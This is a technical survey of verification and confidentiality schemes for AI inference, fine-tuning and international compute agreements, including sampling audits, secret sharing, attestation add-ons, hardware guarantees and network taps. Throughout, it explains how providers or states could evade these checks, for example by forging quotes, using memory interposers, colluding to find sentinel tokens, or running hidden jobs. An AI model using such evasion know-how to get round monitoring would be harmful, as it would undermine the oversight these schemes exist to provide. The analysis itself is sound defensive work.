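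The performance figures come from a simulation and leave out most of the checking. Chan and colleagues report $0.07 and 0.8 seconds per query when 1% of answers need a proof. In their tables, checking one proof on Ethereum costs $45 and generating it takes more than 1,200 seconds. Proving 1% of answers individually would therefore add an average of $0.45 and 12 seconds per query. One proof per selected batch of 100 would add only about half a cent and 0.12 seconds. The reported figures are therefore plausible for the algorithm as written, but that algorithm catches far less than the security analysis assumes. The paper also claims 99% of normal throughput, but it assumes a 15% slowdown for confidential mode, which would leave about 87%.

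Cheaper proofs have since weakened the reason for checking so few answers. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request, proving 1% of answers would add less than a tenth of a cent per answer on average, not counting Ethereum's fees.

### Fines without a blockchain

Most AI companies don't post deposits, but a contract or a licence could set a fine by the same inequality. A fine or deposit deters only the party that pays it. An intruder on the provider's server loses nothing when the provider is penalised, although the penalty gives the provider a stronger reason to keep intruders out. A fine also can't deter a provider whose motive isn't money, or whose gain from cheating outweighs even the risk of losing everything it owns. This is one reason rival states need higher sampling rates than customers do.

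Lim and Yong don't specify what should happen when a provider refuses to prove an answer selected for the sample. If refusing carries a lighter penalty than failing verification, a cheater will always refuse, so the penalties should be the same. A machine crash needn't excuse a refusal, because the commitment still fixes the answer and the provider can prove it a day later. But a heavy penalty is fair only if honest answers almost never fail, so it would be unfair to a service whose floating-point results differ from those of the version the proof covers.

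The customer may also have to convince a court or a regulator. It helps if the provider signs the commitments, because the provider can't later deny having made them. Lim and Yong note that if the random number came from a private exchange with the customer, an outsider also needs authenticated evidence of that exchange. Using a public beacon with a dated record of the commitments mostly avoids this problem.

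### Sampling a fine-tuning run

In AFTune (March 2026), the customer can also pick blocks of a fine-tuning run for the enclave to recompute. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the provider has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks. Checking 10 blocks at random has about a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of exposing the provider.

The detection rate depends mainly on how many blocks an attack has to alter. These figures are calculations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2,048 training examples, with each block covering four layers and eight steps.

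| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, only where examples enter | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

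Poisoned examples show up only in the blocks where training data enters the model, so a customer worried about them should check those blocks. The 97.8% figure seems to be based on checking 10% of all blocks, which would be about four-fifths of the entry blocks. The last row covers the training counterpart of the single false answer, and checking half of the run gives only a 50% chance of detecting it.

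Jin and colleagues recommend that the customer wait to start checking until training has ended and all the commitments are in, because the provider must not learn the customer's choices early. If the customer starts sooner, the provider can see how often the enclave runs and which blocks it loads, and can falsify the parts that seem to be checked less often.

Recording the evidence lengthened the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11 to 28%, depending on block size, and took 179 to 304 GB of storage per 2,048 examples. Checking one block in the enclave took 30 seconds to two minutes. Larger blocks reduce the overhead of recording, but an attack then affects fewer blocks, so the same sampling rate is less likely to catch it.

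Jin and colleagues found that when a model computes answers in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, a provider could push it toward a different output by changing its activations by about as much as ordinary rounding does, so no tolerance would reliably separate tampering from rounding. They recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the service slower. They also point out that the attacker would have to calculate the right change before the customer expects a reply, which makes the attack difficult in practice but doesn't rule it out.

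A larger sample doesn't protect AFTune against a stolen attestation key. But the commitments would still be useful, because an auditor with access to the weights could recompute the same blocks on its own machine.

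## Spreading trust over several chip makers and organisations

A provider can avoid depending on one chip maker by splitting a secret across enclaves from several makers, so that no single maker's enclave ever holds all of it. This can keep the secret safe even from an entirely dishonest maker. Alternatively, the provider can ask another organisation to vouch for the machine that signed an attestation quote, but this second signature only adds another party whose honesty matters.

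### Multiplying numbers that neither enclave holds

Suppose a model runs on two servers, one with an Intel enclave and one with an AMD enclave. They have to multiply a weight $w = 7$ by an activation $x = 12$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The provider splits the weight, the customer splits the activation, and each enclave receives one share of each.

The enclaves also need a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. A dealer splits each of the three into shares in advance.

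| | Value | Intel's share | AMD's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 7 | 30 | 78 |
| Activation $x$ | 12 | 90 | 23 |
| $a$ | 3 | 60 | 44 |
| $b$ | 5 | 11 | 95 |
| $c = ab$ | 15 | 50 | 66 |

Each enclave subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $w$ and sends the result to the other. The results are 71 and 34, which add up to $d = w - a = 4$. In the same way, 79 and 29 give $e = x - b = 7$. Because $w = a + d$ and $x = b + e$,

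$$wx = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e$$

Each enclave computes its share of the first three terms, and the Intel enclave also adds $de = 28$. The Intel enclave gets $50 + 4\cdot 11 + 7\cdot 60 + 28 = 542$, which is 37 modulo 101. The AMD enclave gets $66 + 4\cdot 95 + 7\cdot 44 = 754$, which is 47 modulo 101. The two results add up to 84, which is $7 \cdot 12$.

An attacker who reads everything in the Intel enclave learns its five shares and the values $d$ and $e$. Every possible pair of weight and activation is still equally likely, however much computing power the attacker has, because each pair fits exactly one set of AMD shares.

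The data therefore stays secret if either maker's enclave is sound, but a single compromised enclave can still corrupt the result. If someone controls the Intel enclave and adds 1 to its last share, the customer gets 85 instead of 84 and can't detect the change. Stronger protocols attach a tag to each value. The dealer picks a secret multiplier, say 9, and splits it between the enclaves, which then hold shares of $9v$ alongside shares of each value $v$. The tag for 84 is 756, or 49 modulo 101. An attacker who controls one enclave and raises the value to 85 must also raise the tag by 9 to avoid detection. The multiplier can be any number from 1 to 100, so the attacker has only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. Real systems use a much larger modulus, which makes a correct guess far less likely.

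The dealer remains a weak point because anyone who knows $a$ and sees $d$ can compute $w$. The choice of dealer therefore matters as much as the choice of enclaves.

### Signal's key recovery

The messaging service Signal has built a system of this type, called SVR3, for its users' backup keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user who loses a phone can recover the key with a short PIN. SVR3 uses Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's, and Amazon's Nitro enclaves in Amazon's own cloud.

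For each user, each of the three enclave clusters holds a key to a random-looking function. The phone masks the PIN before sending it, and an enclave applies its function to the masked PIN. The masking hides both the PIN and the result from the enclave. The phone then removes the mask and combines the three outputs to recover the backup key. The enclaves get no indication of whether the PIN was right, so each one counts every attempt and deletes its function key when the count reaches a limit.

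Every guess needs all three clusters, so an attacker who controls two of them still gets only as many guesses as the third allows. Controlling all three removes the limit, and the attacker can then try all 10,000 possibilities for a four-digit PIN.

Someone with access to a server's memory bus could reset the counter by restoring old memory contents, which is called a rewind attack. Signal therefore keeps seven copies of each cluster's data in different places, and at least five must agree before an attempt goes ahead. Any two groups of five out of seven overlap in at least three servers, so rolling back two servers isn't enough to erase an attempt.

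SVR3 is cheap because it does little work for each user. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a request took 365 milliseconds on average. In July 2024, an early version was serving millions of people while Signal was still rolling out the full system.

This arrangement reduces availability, since the failure of one cluster blocks recovery. Connell and colleagues accept this because most phones still hold the key and can make a new backup elsewhere. Only people who lose their phones after the failure and before making the new backup lose their data.

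Its security depends on nobody breaking all three clusters before Signal can replace one. Replacement can be slow because data moves to new enclaves only through users' phones, and a new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone. Signal also writes the app and the program inside the enclaves, so a serious mistake in either could affect all three clusters.

An AI company could split the key that decrypts its weights $W$ in the same way, so that no single cloud or chip maker could decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights. But SVR3 only returns a secret and doesn't compute with it. To run the model, an enclave has to reassemble the key and load all of $W$, and from then on the secrecy of the weights depends on that enclave's maker. If all three key servers release their shares to anyone with a valid Intel quote, an attacker who forges one Intel quote can get all three shares.

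### Parties that trust different things

The participants in a joint computation may disagree about how much to trust enclaves. *Hybrid Trust Multi-party Computation with Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2022) lets each participant choose full trust, partial trust or none. Partial trust means believing that an enclave keeps its cryptographic keys secret but may leak the other data it handles.

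In one example, a government asks several banks how much its departments spent in a given year. The banks don't trust one another's enclaves with customer records, but the government trusts the enclaves with its question. An enclave at each bank selects the matching records from that bank's own database. The banks then combine these records with MPC, so no bank has to trust another's hardware to keep its records private.

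An observer might infer something about the question from the data passed between the two stages, or even from the number of matching records. Wu and colleagues therefore run the second stage several times on randomly chosen parts of the first stage's output.

A query that selected a quarter of about a million records took 165.82 seconds with two servers. The paper reports a speedup of more than 18,752 times over purely cryptographic methods, which implies the slowest of them would take about 36 days.

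The hybrid method is fast because each bank can do most of its work alone. A closed language model on the provider's own machine would not need the second stage, because the provider already owns the weights and only the customer's prompt $x$ needs an enclave. This is ordinary confidential inference. The hybrid method becomes useful when several owners each hold something private, such as hospitals that will not share the records a model needs. If two companies each held part of the weights, they would have to do almost every step jointly, and little of the speedup would remain.

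### When the chip deals the shares

Servers that have only Beaver triples need many exchanges of messages for steps such as comparisons. Function secret sharing reduces this to one exchange. The servers hide an input of 12 by adding a random mask, say 50, and reveal the sum, 62. A dealer has already split the function "subtract 50, then apply $g$" into two keys, neither of which reveals the 50. Each server applies its key to 62 and gets a share of $g(12)$.

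Each key works only once, so the dealer must supply enormous numbers of them. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proposes generating the keys inside a small protected module on each server's GPU. An earlier accelerator, DFA, did this for servers that follow the protocol. The new design, VIGOR-DFA, also handles a server whose operating system or GPU deviates from it. The module attaches tags like those described above and fixes the exact data before drawing the random challenges for the checks. It releases an answer only after the checks pass.

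The table gives figures for BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, reading 128 tokens.

| Source of the keys | Detects a cheating server | Data sent in advance | Time on a local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside dealer | No | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s |
| Module on each server (DFA) | No | 0.1 GB | 1.42 s |
| Outside dealer, with tags | Yes | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s |
| Module on each server (VIGOR-DFA) | Yes | Under 1 MB | 3.83 s |

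The times for the two designs with tags come from a performance model calibrated on DFA. A GPU maker would have to build the module into its chips before anyone could use it, though the additions to DFA take up only 0.145 square millimetres.

VIGOR-DFA removes the host's software and the GPU's arithmetic from the root of trust, but not the module. Because the module is also the dealer, it has the mask and can read the inputs. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that function secret sharing therefore adds no formal secrecy over letting the module evaluate those steps directly, which would take 3.82 seconds instead of 3.83. Anyone who breaks one module can read the inputs. Buying the two modules from different makers would therefore make secrecy worse, because either maker could expose the inputs.

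The design is also far from practical for current models. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, so 3.83 seconds is roughly 270 picoseconds per parameter and token, compared with 0.56 picoseconds for a FlashProve proof. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size and FlashProve doesn't hide prompts from the provider. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an outside dealer would have to supply 256 GB of keys per query, even without tags.

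All these times are also for a local network. Two servers on one local network are probably in a building run by a single company, which could open both machines. Moving one server to another company's building would add a delay to every exchange between them.

### Verification through private inference

A provider who can't tell which tokens the customer will check has to compute all of them properly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, from February 2026, bases a check on this:

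1. A trusted party runs the approved model on many short sequences of tokens and publishes the scores it gives to each possible next token.
2. The customer picks one sequence at random and scatters its tokens, called sentinels, through the prompt. The customer also sets the attention step so that sentinels see only each other and don't affect the answer.
3. The provider runs the model on the whole text under MPC or another method that hides it, and returns the scores at every position.
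4. The customer compares the scores at the sentinels with the published ones.

Three sentinels are enough, so a prompt of 100 tokens needs about 3% more computation. A provider who guessed their positions could compute those three tokens correctly and ignore the rest, but the chance of guessing right is 1 in 176,851 for a 100-token prompt and 1 in 680 for a 14-token prompt.

The comparison detects very small changes to a model. The researchers added up the differences between two sets of scores for 50,000 sequences per model. Ordinary variation between GPU runs never exceeded 10.9. A single step of fine-tuning changed the total by at least 471, and compressing the weights to 8 bits changed it by at least 3,499. The researchers suggest rejecting any total above 15 to 20.

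The check is weaker against a provider who changes only part of the computation. Skipping one token of 103 goes unnoticed 97% of the time, although it saves almost no computation. An intruder who controls a server could do more damage. Under a simple MPC protocol, they could probably choose the next word by adding a large number to its score at the last position. A sentinel occupies that position only 3 times in 103, so the check would usually miss the change.

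The 3% also comes on top of the private inference, which is slow. A variant that adds noise, run with the MPC system SIGMA, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The zero-knowledge method appears to be zkLLM, which is far slower than FlashProve, so a proof may now be faster than this alternative. The sentinels still make sense for a customer who wants to hide prompts and would use MPC anyway.

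This check works only if the provider cannot find the sentinels, so collusion is the main concern. If the servers in an MPC protocol pool their shares, they can read the whole prompt, run the approved model on the three sentinel tokens, and use a cheaper model for the rest. A provider that operates both servers can do this alone. SIGMA also needs an honest dealer, and Xue and colleagues class it among the systems that are secure only if both servers follow the protocol. That assumption makes it poorly suited to catching a server that deviates, so a careful customer would want a protocol with tags.

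An enclave could be used instead of MPC to hide the prompt, but then the sentinels would not be a backup for attestation, because a provider who can forge a quote or read the enclave's memory can also see the sentinels. The method assumes public weights, though a regulator with access to a closed model could prepare the published scores.

### A second endorsement of the same machine

The designs in this group keep the secret whole and add evidence of who has custody of the chip, which an ordinary attestation quote omits.

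Proof of Cloud, by Rezabek and colleagues, compares a quote from Intel's TDX with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, found in many servers, that records hashes of the software loaded at startup and signs them. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and may supply a virtual TPM instead of a physical one. The TPM and TDX separately record the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and startup options. The verifier accepts only if the two records match, so a forger needs both an Intel quote and a matching quote signed with a key that the cloud company has certified.

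The two records don't match automatically, so a program inside the virtual machine has to recalculate some values from the startup log. The prototype works only on Intel chips, because AMD chips measure the virtual machine only at launch, which leaves too little to compare. The virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the hypervisor beneath it. When the customer rents a whole machine, another Intel feature measures the hypervisor too.

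Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses a certificate instead of a second live signature. The organisation that houses a machine signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then looks for the same identifier in the certificate. A key stolen from a chip elsewhere doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker certified it for a different identifier. The check took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 for a TPM quote in Proof of Cloud. The scheme works with Intel and AMD chips, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

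TEE Anchor gives no protection against the maker, because the certificate covers only a fixed number. A dishonest maker could certify a new key for an identifier that the organisation has already endorsed. TEE Anchor also relies on keys never leaving endorsed machines. The Milan extraction needed only control of the host's software, so an intruder could take a key from a guarded building and use it elsewhere until somebody noticed.

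Intel has a version for its own chips, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose name refers to a separate project, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Members inspect machines in person or use other evidence of location, and a majority must approve each entry. One corrupt member therefore can't add a false location, a protection that neither TEE Anchor nor a single cloud company's certificate can offer.

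*CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines attestation from an AMD enclave and a TPM into one report, which made attestation 24% more efficient. The stated aim is to end reliance on a single hardware root of trust, but the security analysis assumes that both the enclave and the TPM are sound, so it doesn't establish what happens if one fails. A single certificate authority for the whole cluster also certifies both keys, so whoever controls it could certify a false enclave and a false TPM together.

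None of these designs helps a regulator if an AI company guards its own data centre and certifies its own chips. TEE Anchor would let the regulator or an auditor inspect the chips and certify them instead, but somebody would have to make sure that nobody opened the machines afterwards.

### Google's either-or claim

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design for analysing data from people's phones. The phones encrypt their data before uploading it. A long-running enclave service holds the decryption keys and releases data only to enclaves that run an approved series of operations. These operations typically add random noise, so the results reveal little about any one person. The code that matters for privacy is open to inspection.

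Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. That would make the maker and the operator two independent safeguards. The argument needs the following premises:

1. If the hardware keeps its guarantees, no one can misuse the data without leaving public evidence.
2. If the hardware fails, the data stays private unless someone on the platform exploits the failure.
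3. The person who could exploit a failure cannot also cause it.

The premise that the hardware works is mostly sound, but it guarantees less than it seems to. Anyone who reads a program or policy can see that it leaks data or allows too much, but phones may have uploaded data under it before anyone does. The paper also leaves out side channels, such as the timing of operations and the sizes of messages, which can reveal data even when the chip works as its maker promises.

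For failed hardware, the premise amounts to trusting the operator, as users of an ordinary cloud service already do. This is reasonable if the failure is a flaw that an honest operator never uses, but less reasonable if the maker planted the flaw, because the chip could then leak secrets and an honest operator might never notice. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Silent Two-party Computation Assisted by Semi-trusted Hardware* that participants typically contact an outside server to check attestation, and that an untrustworthy maker's chip could leak secrets to that server through a backdoor or a hidden message.

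The weakest premise is that the party who causes the failure is not the one who exploits it. The data centre's operator can fit an interposer to its own servers, so a single dishonest party can read the data. The chip maker will still have kept its promises, because Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their guarantees. Eichner and colleagues put physical attacks out of scope because they say these require great sophistication, but the cheap interposer attacks of 2025 have weakened that argument.

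The claim therefore holds against a remote intruder, a careless data scientist or a corrupt programmer, none of whom has physical access to the chips, but not against whoever owns the building. Eichner and colleagues describe MPC as a future addition to cover enclave failures, and holding shares in another company's building would address this gap.

### How independent the makers are

Splitting a secret between chips from two makers helps only if the same attack doesn't work on both. Intel and AMD servers use memory modules built to the same standards, so an interposer made for one can often work on the other. Both also use the deterministic memory encryption that TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploited.

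AMD protects its attestation key better, but that doesn't protect the secret shares, which sit in the virtual machine's memory. TEE.fail could expose that memory on both makers' chips, so an attacker with physical access to both servers could collect both shares with the same equipment. Using chips from different makers protects against a dishonest maker or a firmware flaw, but protecting against interposers requires putting the servers in different buildings with different owners. Signal's design does both, except that Amazon makes the Nitro enclaves and also runs the cloud that hosts them.

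GPUs add another dependency. If the Intel server and the AMD server both pass their shares to NVIDIA GPUs, a flaw or backdoor in NVIDIA's chips could expose both sets of shares. AMD and NVIDIA also rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their leading chips. Tampering with a design at the factory would be difficult, but both companies face that risk.

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American companies, so a US government order could in principle apply to every chip maker and cloud provider in Signal's system. Arm, a British company, has designed its own enclaves for virtual machines, but Sakurai had to test TEE Anchor on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

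### Another guarantee or another signer

These designs differ in whether they limit what one completely dishonest participant can do. In Signal's system, a dishonest chip maker holds numbers that are useless without the others, whereas in Proof of Cloud a dishonest cloud company can sign anything.

| Design | What it adds | Who could defeat it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's key recovery | Secrecy from any two of three clusters | Signal, through its app |
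| Hybrid-trust MPC | Secrecy of each bank's records from the other banks | The enclave's maker, for the question but not for other banks' records |
| VIGOR-DFA | Checks on the host and the GPU | The maker of either module |
| Sentinel tokens | A statistical check on the model | Anyone who can read the whole prompt |
| Proof of Cloud | A second live signature | The cloud company |
| TEE Anchor | A certificate for the chip's identifier | The chip's maker, or the organisation that houses it |
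| CCxTrust | A TPM report | The cluster's certificate authority |
| Confidential federated computations | Public code and rules for using data | The owner of the building |

An additional signer can still be useful, even in designs that rely on secret sharing. A customer who splits a prompt between two enclaves needs to know that different parties control them, and the shares contain no evidence of this. Somebody has to inspect the buildings where the enclaves run and sign a statement about them.

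## Verification between states that distrust each other's chips

Rival governments have no reason to accept statements signed by each other's inspectors. Suppose two of them agree that nobody will train a model with more than a set amount of computation, or release one before it has passed certain tests. Each government is then the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Each can give orders to the chip makers and cloud companies on its territory, so the other must assume it can forge quotes with those companies' keys. The chance $q$ that a cheating prover has a usable key is then close to 1, so a quote provides almost no evidence.

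The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. A monitoring device that the verifier installs in the prover's data centre could copy model weights or shut down the machines. Any workable system therefore has to protect the verifier from false reports and the prover from spying and sabotage, without relying on a third party that both trust.

### Hardware that both sides accept

One approach is to build a monitoring chip that each state can check for itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such a system, called FlexHEG. A guarantee processor, a small chip with an open design, sits next to the AI accelerator and checks that its work follows agreed rules. If someone tampers with the secure enclosure around both chips, the enclosure either shows signs of it or disables the accelerator. In the more robust version, everything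 that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the accelerator itself.

Guarantee processors could limit the size of a training run. The operator first declares a list of devices that will exchange data. Each processor then creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and gives that key only to the devices on the list. An accelerator that isn't on the list can't decrypt the data it receives, so limiting the length of the list limits the size of the cluster. The processors can also count operations and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed figure, without revealing anything else about the model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

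The enclosure is harder to get right. If inspectors visit regularly, it only has to show whether someone has opened it. If the limit must hold even against a government that openly breaks the agreement, the enclosure has to destroy the accelerator before an intruder can disable the guarantee processor, for example by discharging capacitors into it. It must also let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

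Both governments also have to believe that the design contains no back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A joint project in which engineers justify every choice to their rivals would make such a weakness harder to hide. If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one nested inside the other.

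This builds the "both must pass" rule into hardware, with the usual drawback that either check can block an honest user. A hidden command in one bloc's processor could stop the other bloc's data centres in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors with a majority vote, which would prevent this, but two rivals would need a third maker that both consider neutral. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then have a reason to make them strong. They rule this out for the guarantee processor because its maker could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

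Even a well-designed device needs protection from tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each bloc on site and thoroughly testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone slips 1,000 doctored devices into production, the tests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. For ten doctored devices, the chance is only 1%. A forbidden training run would need a large number of doctored chips, but a single one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The tests are therefore much better at protecting a limit on training than at keeping a model secret.

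### Whether anyone can audit a chip

All of this requires inspectors who can tell what a chip really does. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that hardware auditability is the biggest problem with using enclaves to verify an international agreement. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, but doesn't necessarily express the institute's views.

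Anyone can rebuild open-source software and compare its hash with the one in an attestation quote, but nobody can check a chip this way. Its design, supply chain and manufacture are mostly secret, and an auditor whom the maker admits to the factory becomes another party to trust. Gloria Z finds the maker's root key the hardest part to accept, since whoever controls it can forge quotes. A possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The maker would then have no key to insert, but someone would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

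Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. For about three decades, researchers have tried to build electronic instruments that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness. Comparing a chip with its published design under a microscope isn't enough, because researchers have sabotaged chips without adding components or changing the layout. They changed only the dopants, the impurities that give each part of the silicon its electrical properties.

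Gloria Z is more hopeful than this record suggests. Open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, are now used in commercial products, and companies that sell private AI services already have a business reason to make their enclaves auditable. Governments could build on equipment that customers have paid for. But Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service secure against a hostile state. Users of a private chatbot don't need a chip that would satisfy a rival state's intelligence agency, so the security they demand will probably fall well short of what a treaty requires.

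*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, explains why AI chips are a poor place for verification features. Chipmakers are under pressure to favour speed over security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024 alone. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device can be simpler and is far cheaper to replace.

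### Cross-checks between devices that each side trusts separately

The two governments could also do without a shared chip. Each would trust only the electronics it built itself, and each would be able to check everything that the other's devices send out. The parts that both have to accept would be passive ones, such as optical splitters, which divert some of the light in a fibre to a second path. A splitter contains no logic, so inspectors can examine it, and they can take one away at random to a laboratory. The complete system exists only as a design, which would work as follows:

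1. A splitter sits on the fibre that connects a group of a few hundred AI chips with the outside world. It copies all traffic to a tap, a simple device that the verifier built and that nobody can reprogram.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and signs the hashes. The prover stores the traffic itself, or keeps enough information to reproduce it exactly.
3. A second splitter shows the prover what the tap is sending. The prover computes the same hashes and confirms that the message contains nothing else.
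4. The prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at irregular intervals. This removes any message hidden in the colour or timing of the light. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the hashes are unchanged.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the data centre over a one-way link.
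6. In a sealed room on the site, which might hold as few as three racks of equipment, each government runs its own computers. The prover supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes. Both sets of computers confirm that it matches the hashes, rerun the AI job and test it against the agreed rules.
7. If the two sets of computers reach the same result, it leaves the room in an agreed form, such as "compliant", by the same checked route as the hashes.

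The hashes are commitments, so the prover cannot change the traffic once it learns which part it has to explain. The prover protects its secrets with its own equipment, which inspects every outgoing message, and the verifier relies on its own taps and computers to establish that the result is true. A disagreement in the sealed room stops only an audit, whereas one between two guarantee processors would stop the data centre. The verifier could still deliberately cause faults and use each one to leak a single bit, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

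Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to verify completely. The verifier can use a small, simple device to control the accelerator. This device supplies the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a doctored accelerator can't copy it. The accelerator could still produce a match by taking the same shortcut as the chips under inspection, so the verifier has good reason to use accelerators of a different make. For results to match exactly across makes, the prover must record whatever determined the order of its additions, including how many requests it processed together.

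Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace the sealed room. The prover would show that the traffic behind a chosen hash contains a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with $y = f(W,x)$, and the verifier's computers would never handle $W$ or $x$. Even today's computationally demanding proofs might be practical, because the number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. The taps would still be needed, because a proof about one request is no evidence about requests that the prover left out.

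A tap records only the traffic on its own fibre. A hidden radio transmitter or a signal on the power line could carry results out unrecorded, so the design also needs guards, cameras, electrical filters and radio jamming. The design suits inference better than training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model largely by themselves, but a big training run spreads over a whole cluster. The verifier would have to monitor that cluster as one group or tap the much heavier traffic between its chips.

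Monitored chips could also run a secret job whose results leave much later. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker to test what is in a machine's memory. In one form of this test, the verifier fills the memory with incompressible random data, then asks for pieces from unpredictable positions. A machine can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another machine takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. A late reply therefore suggests that the random data is stored elsewhere and the memory holds something undeclared.

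### Cheaters who don't want to be caught

Random audits rely on cheaters fearing exposure. Before Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, cryptographers had mostly studied parties who follow a protocol's instructions and parties who will do anything. The paper defines an adversary between these extremes, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of $\varepsilon$ if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

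In the main example of a two-party computation, one party encrypts a circuit and the other runs it. The first party could encrypt a different circuit from the one they agreed on, so it has to send two copies. The second party opens and inspects one at random, then runs the other. If the first party has altered one copy, the chance of catching it is 1/2. With ten copies, of which the second party opens nine, the chance is 9/10. The most efficient version takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes everyone follows the instructions.

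The deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ determines the minimum penalty, by the same inequality that sets a provider's deposit or fine. The penalty must exceed the gain from cheating when $\varepsilon = 1/2$, but only a ninth of that gain when $\varepsilon = 9/10$.

Aumann and Lindell point out that their definition doesn't prevent successful cheating. An adversary that accepts the risk may learn another party's secrets or falsify the result, and later exposure doesn't undo this. A government that expects one hidden training run to give it a decisive military lead may decide the gain outweighs any penalty its rivals could impose. The definition also doesn't cover a government that leaves the agreement openly, since it can disconnect the taps and carry on. The main advantage of the FlexHEG approach is that its enclosure could stop such a government by destroying the accelerator, provided the enclosure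 withstands a state's engineers.

The definition also requires that honest parties accuse only those who cheated. This is hard to achieve in a data centre, where a mismatch may come from a cosmic ray or a software bug. If one honest audit in 10,000 fails and the verifier runs 1,000 a day, a failure will occur about every ten days. If the governments dismiss all such failures as accidents, a cheater can go undetected, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement won't last long. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response that starts with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The verifier could then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster, and finally impose partial penalties.

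### Undeclared computing

The most serious objection to all the methods above is that a state can comply at every declared site and break the agreement at a secret data centre, which produces no quotes, proofs or hashes.

A state can also hide work inside a known site. An enclave's quote covers one virtual machine, and Gloria Z notes that the host could start a second, unmonitored one. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, 1% of capacity is $10^{17}$ operations per second. At that rate, reaching $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, would take about 116 days.

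Baker and colleagues break the problem down into four claims that a verifier has to check:

- The declared jobs took place as the prover described them.
- Those jobs complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

Quotes, proofs and reruns mostly concern the first two claims. A rational cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the weakest check largely determines how strong the system is. If a verifier would detect a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a cheater will build the data centre, and improving the proofs won't help.

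Their answer is to build six layers of verification, each of which would address all four claims.

| Layer | Evidence about declared sites | Evidence about hidden sites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of all jobs | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Hardware flaws and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Records of each chip's whereabouts from factory to destruction | Strongest versions need redesigned equipment near the chips |
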